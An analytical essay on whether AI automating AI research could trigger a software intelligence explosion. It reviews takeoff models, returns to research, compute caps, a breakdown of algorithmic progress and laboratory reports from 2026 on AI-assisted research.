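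A model of AI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in capabilities after AI automates AI research, makes the same assumption. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with a system that can do all AI research and took 10^29 FLOPs and 100 days to train. From then on, half of the training compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the system. In symbols, if c is the physical compute spent on retraining each day and F is the total effective training compute, then

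dF/dt = c·S(t)

On the first day, each FLOP of retraining adds one effective FLOP. After 60 days, each adds four, and F has grown from 10^29 to 1.6×10^29. F reaches 2.5×10^29 after 100 days and 1.3×10^30 after 200. The accompanying text describes the increase after 200 days as 100-fold, but these figures give a 13-fold increase. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to F, so they find algorithms faster, which makes F grow faster. With the model's main settings, capabilities go to infinity after about 16 months, or after 5 months if improvements need no retraining, though in reality some other limit would come first.

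The amount of hardware stays fixed in this scenario, so the model's forecast depends on a long series of discoveries that each make training more efficient at a fixed budget. The assumed pace of these discoveries is based on a period when budgets were growing.

### The software intelligence explosion

The takeoff model is one version of a more general argument. If AI systems can do AI research, their work makes training more efficient. The same hardware then produces better AI systems, which make training more efficient again. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop accelerates progress without additional hardware.

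Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research. Epoch AI's review of software progress defines them by a parameter r: doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Let R be the cumulative research effort, so that efficiency is proportional to R^r, and suppose that the AI researchers' output is proportional to efficiency. In suitable units,

dR/dt = R^r

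Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling of R takes 16% less time than the one before when r = 1.25, and 15% more when r = 0.8. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Forethought's middle estimate is that efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.25. Retraining raises this to about six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training run instead of improving the model. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

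The measured rate of algorithmic progress enters through r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R. Their full condition for self-sustaining acceleration also includes how strongly better AI raises research effort (e_R) and how strongly better algorithms raise AI capabilities (e_C):

(g_A/g_R) · e_R · e_C > 1

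They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so g_A/g_R is 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark scale. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, which gives e_C = 6.5 and a threshold of about 0.15 for e_R. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point made research at least 15% more productive.

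Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. If AI gave them no productivity gain at the start of that period, the increase was about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

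This result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The table recalculates the threshold for other rates, with research effort still tripling every year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Returns to research (g_A/g_R) | e_R needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review | 2.10 | 0.07 |
| 3× | Fit to published language models | 1.00 | 0.15 |
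| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.37 | 0.42 |

At 10× a year, the required value falls below the estimate of 0.09, so the result changes from "no self-sustaining acceleration" to "acceleration already under way". In Epoch AI's review, Ho also argues that the higher rate makes an explosion more likely. Ho expects the higher rate to raise the returns several-fold, whereas under this formula it roughly doubles them.

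The comparison assumes that research effort grows no faster than before, which is doubtful for the most recent period. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort also grew tenfold a year, the returns would again equal 1.

Scale dependence weakens the argument because dividing g_A by g_R attributes all the gain in efficiency to research. If part of the gain came from using the Transformer with ever larger budgets, the true returns to research are lower. The value of e_C is also less certain. Cunningham and colleagues take it from the effect of additional training compute on capabilities, which is valid only if better algorithms and more compute have interchangeable effects.

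Ho thinks this bottleneck outweighs the higher rate, and now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before writing the review. Ho still puts the probability of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%, and does not rule out an explosion, partly because better data, such as new reinforcement learning environments, might improve models without larger training runs.

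### Algorithms that need compute to work

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme form of the bottleneck. The usual model sets capabilities C equal to the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capabilities only until A equals T. With T = 100 in arbitrary units, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, whereas the usual model would give 100,000. Automated researchers with fixed hardware would therefore soon reach a ceiling of C = T².

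The formula also implies that unused algorithms can accumulate. If A is already 1,000 when T rises from 100 to 1,000, capabilities rise 100-fold for a tenfold increase in compute. Capabilities could therefore jump if hardware growth suddenly resumed after a long pause.

Cunningham and colleagues reply to their own extreme case. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to train at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed budget, but they would start if hardware stopped growing. Academic groups with little compute already do this to some extent. Economists call such a shift in research towards whatever is scarce "directed technical change". If this shift worked well, past scale dependence would be weak evidence about progress with fixed compute.

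Forethought's analysis of scale-dependent algorithms gives a different reason why an explosion might still happen. It argues that some improvements can be found only once training runs are large enough, and that more become available as runs grow. A software intelligence explosion that began at 10^32 FLOPs might benefit from many improvements that nobody could have found at 10^27. Past progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to progress after a large expansion of hardware, and the chance of an explosion could be higher. There is little direct evidence for this argument. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers is a suggestive case, because it works poorly in small models, which must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce their successes. However, nobody has measured the method's compute-equivalent gain across scales.

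Direct tests of automated research have so far found quickly diminishing returns. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The test covered only 2026 agents on one heavily optimized task, so it is evidence of how strong the feedback loop is now, not of how strong it could become.

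### What a cap on training compute would allow

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that sets the limit at 10^24 FLOPs. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, so a fixed cap would allow steadily better models. It therefore also would restrict research on algorithms, which its drafters acknowledge would normally be a bad idea.

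The case for restricting research depends on how much a capped developer would gain from better algorithms. The table applies three published rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOPs. The last column shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to match a 10^26 FLOP run that uses the first year's methods. *AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, puts today's largest runs at roughly 10^26 FLOPs.

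| Basis of the rate | Doubling time of efficiency | Effective compute after five years | Time to match 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 181× | 4.4 years |
| Loss at 10^18 FLOPs, 2017–2025 | 13 months | 24× | 7.2 years |
| Benchmark scores at 10^19 FLOPs, 2019–2025 | 18 months (1.57× a year) | 9.5× | 10.2 years |

The 8-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose formula assumes the speedup is the same at every scale. The 1.57× figure comes from the 2026 experiment that combined seven model recipes with seven corpora, so it includes the effect of better public training data.

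Forethought derived the 13-month doubling time from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which gives a total gain of 155× at 10^18 FLOPs. That figure is from the first version of their paper, and the latest version cuts the estimated gain at the 2023 frontier by about half. If the gain at 10^18 FLOPs also fell by half, the doubling time would be about 15 months and the five-year gain 16×. Spreading the original 155× over 2012 to 2023, as *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* does, also lowers the estimate, to 1.6× a year, or about 10× in five years.

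Forethought concludes that a hard cap would be more effective than its supporters assumed, and that restricting research would be less necessary. The 13-month figure is weak support for this because it describes progress at a budget a million times smaller than the proposed cap. The frontier budget for 2025 was around 10^23 FLOPs in that reconstruction, and the gain at that budget over the same eight years was 21,400×, a doubling time of about 7 months. A cap of 10^24 FLOPs would have allowed nearly all of that gain.

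A better argument for the cap is that most of the 21,400× came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla allocation, both public by 2022. A developer at the cap already uses them and can't gain from them again without more compute. Further progress would need new discoveries, and the historical totals give little information about how many remain at 10^24 FLOPs. A cap might also make some discoveries harder, since methods that help mainly at large scale look unimpressive in small experiments. But it would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work well just below the limit.

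A training cap also leaves other ways to improve a model. *GATE* assumes that running a model with 100 times as much compute can be worth 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Developers could also distil models trained before the cap took effect. The three rates in the table cover neither method.

*AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach. It would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more obvious. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers could hardly overlook it.

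The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM shows how strong this effect could be: it grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. If a future method's advantage grew at the same rate, it would increase about 190-fold (2.4^6) over the six tenfold increases in the planned expansion. A method that seemed only marginally better at the beginning could therefore have an advantage of two orders of magnitude by the end, so restricting research would get harder as the permitted runs grew.

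### Byrnes's breakdown of language model progress

The cap calculation treats algorithmic progress as one quantity. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides it into five kinds and argues that the well-known rates mix them up. Byrnes describes the post as a quick attempt by a non-expert.

The narrowest kind is improvement to the learning algorithm itself, such as the architecture and the optimizer. Byrnes estimates that these improvements, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought a gain of at most 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for methods they did not study. At 30% a year, five years under a compute cap would bring a gain of only 3.7×.

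The second group is methods that let models handle long texts, which Byrnes considers important but does not try to quantify. The third is optimizations for particular hardware, such as faster code and lower-precision arithmetic. These can save a lot of time on one machine, but the savings are limited because no processor can be more than 100% busy. The fourth is better data, including synthetic data and distillation. The last is changes that Byrnes thinks are not well described as efficiency gains, such as training models to reason at length or to work with images.

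Byrnes checks these estimates against nanochat's $73 training run. Reaching the same benchmark performance with GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. The reduction is about 600-fold in seven years, and Byrnes suggests a possible split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimizations | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

The split is a guess, but it shows how much the definition matters. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100×, or 1.9× a year. Learning algorithms alone account for 1.26× a year. A forecast would count cheaper hardware twice if it applied the full 600× to physical compute and also counted the growth in compute that a given budget buys.

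Byrnes suspects a subtler form of double-counting in a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about 4× a year. Suppose a company runs its processors at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more processors, communication delays reduce the figure to 40%, and better code brings it back to 60%. The new code is a real 1.5× improvement, but the company's total compute has grown only in proportion to its processors, so a forecaster who already counts the processors should not also count the 1.5×.

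*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the post, supports part of this. It lists large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their hardware's theoretical speed, with no strong upward trend. Byrnes had given optimizations a larger role and revised the post in response.

The same commenter objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations while the field has produced more than 40, including new forms of attention, better ways of balancing experts and the optimizer Muon. One of the paper's authors replied that most of these fall outside the period the paper tries to explain, which ends in mid-2023. That addresses the objection to the paper, but Byrnes's estimate of 2× for all the missing methods still has little support. Another commenter points out that small experiments could miss gains that appear only in large models.

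One commenter disputes the categories and would count reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Byrnes replies that the 8-month estimate used perplexity, not benchmarks, and that Amodei's description of the 4× does not seem to include reinforcement learning. The commenter agrees about Amodei but argues that perplexity is no longer a suitable measure, because only pre-training improves it. Byrnes's replies concern what the earlier estimates measured, but a forecast of what models will be able to do still has to include reinforcement learning somewhere.

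People disagree about whether a low rate of progress implies a slow takeoff. One commenter thinks it does, because software improvements alone would run out before they could sustain a feedback loop. Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion about a future kind of AI not based on language models. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find the right approach, a new approach could become highly efficient very quickly.

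### What laboratories reported in autumn 2026

AI companies could in principle replace these outside estimates with measurements of their own training methods, but recently they have mostly reported other measurements. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic stated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share was under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and humans still supervised the work.

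Google DeepMind's more cautious report in October found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. In terms of effective compute, more compute raises Q and leaves S unchanged.

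By late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. In an interview, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do this without accelerating progress, because its help may only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The two statements are therefore compatible, though they give different impressions.

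None of these figures is a training speedup. Faster coding shortens one part of research, and faster research raises the rate at which training becomes more efficient, but much of the gain can be lost at each step. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If this meant coding had become eight times as fast, and coding had taken up half of all research time, research would be only about 1.8 times as fast, because everything else, such as waiting for experiments, would take as long as before. The additional research might also find smaller improvements than earlier research.

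Faster research could leave training efficiency unchanged if the researchers worked on products or on making models cheaper to run. A company would have to train models with last year's recipe and this year's, then compare the compute each needs to reach the same score, to show a gain in training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns in their model and ask for estimates of it at several scales.
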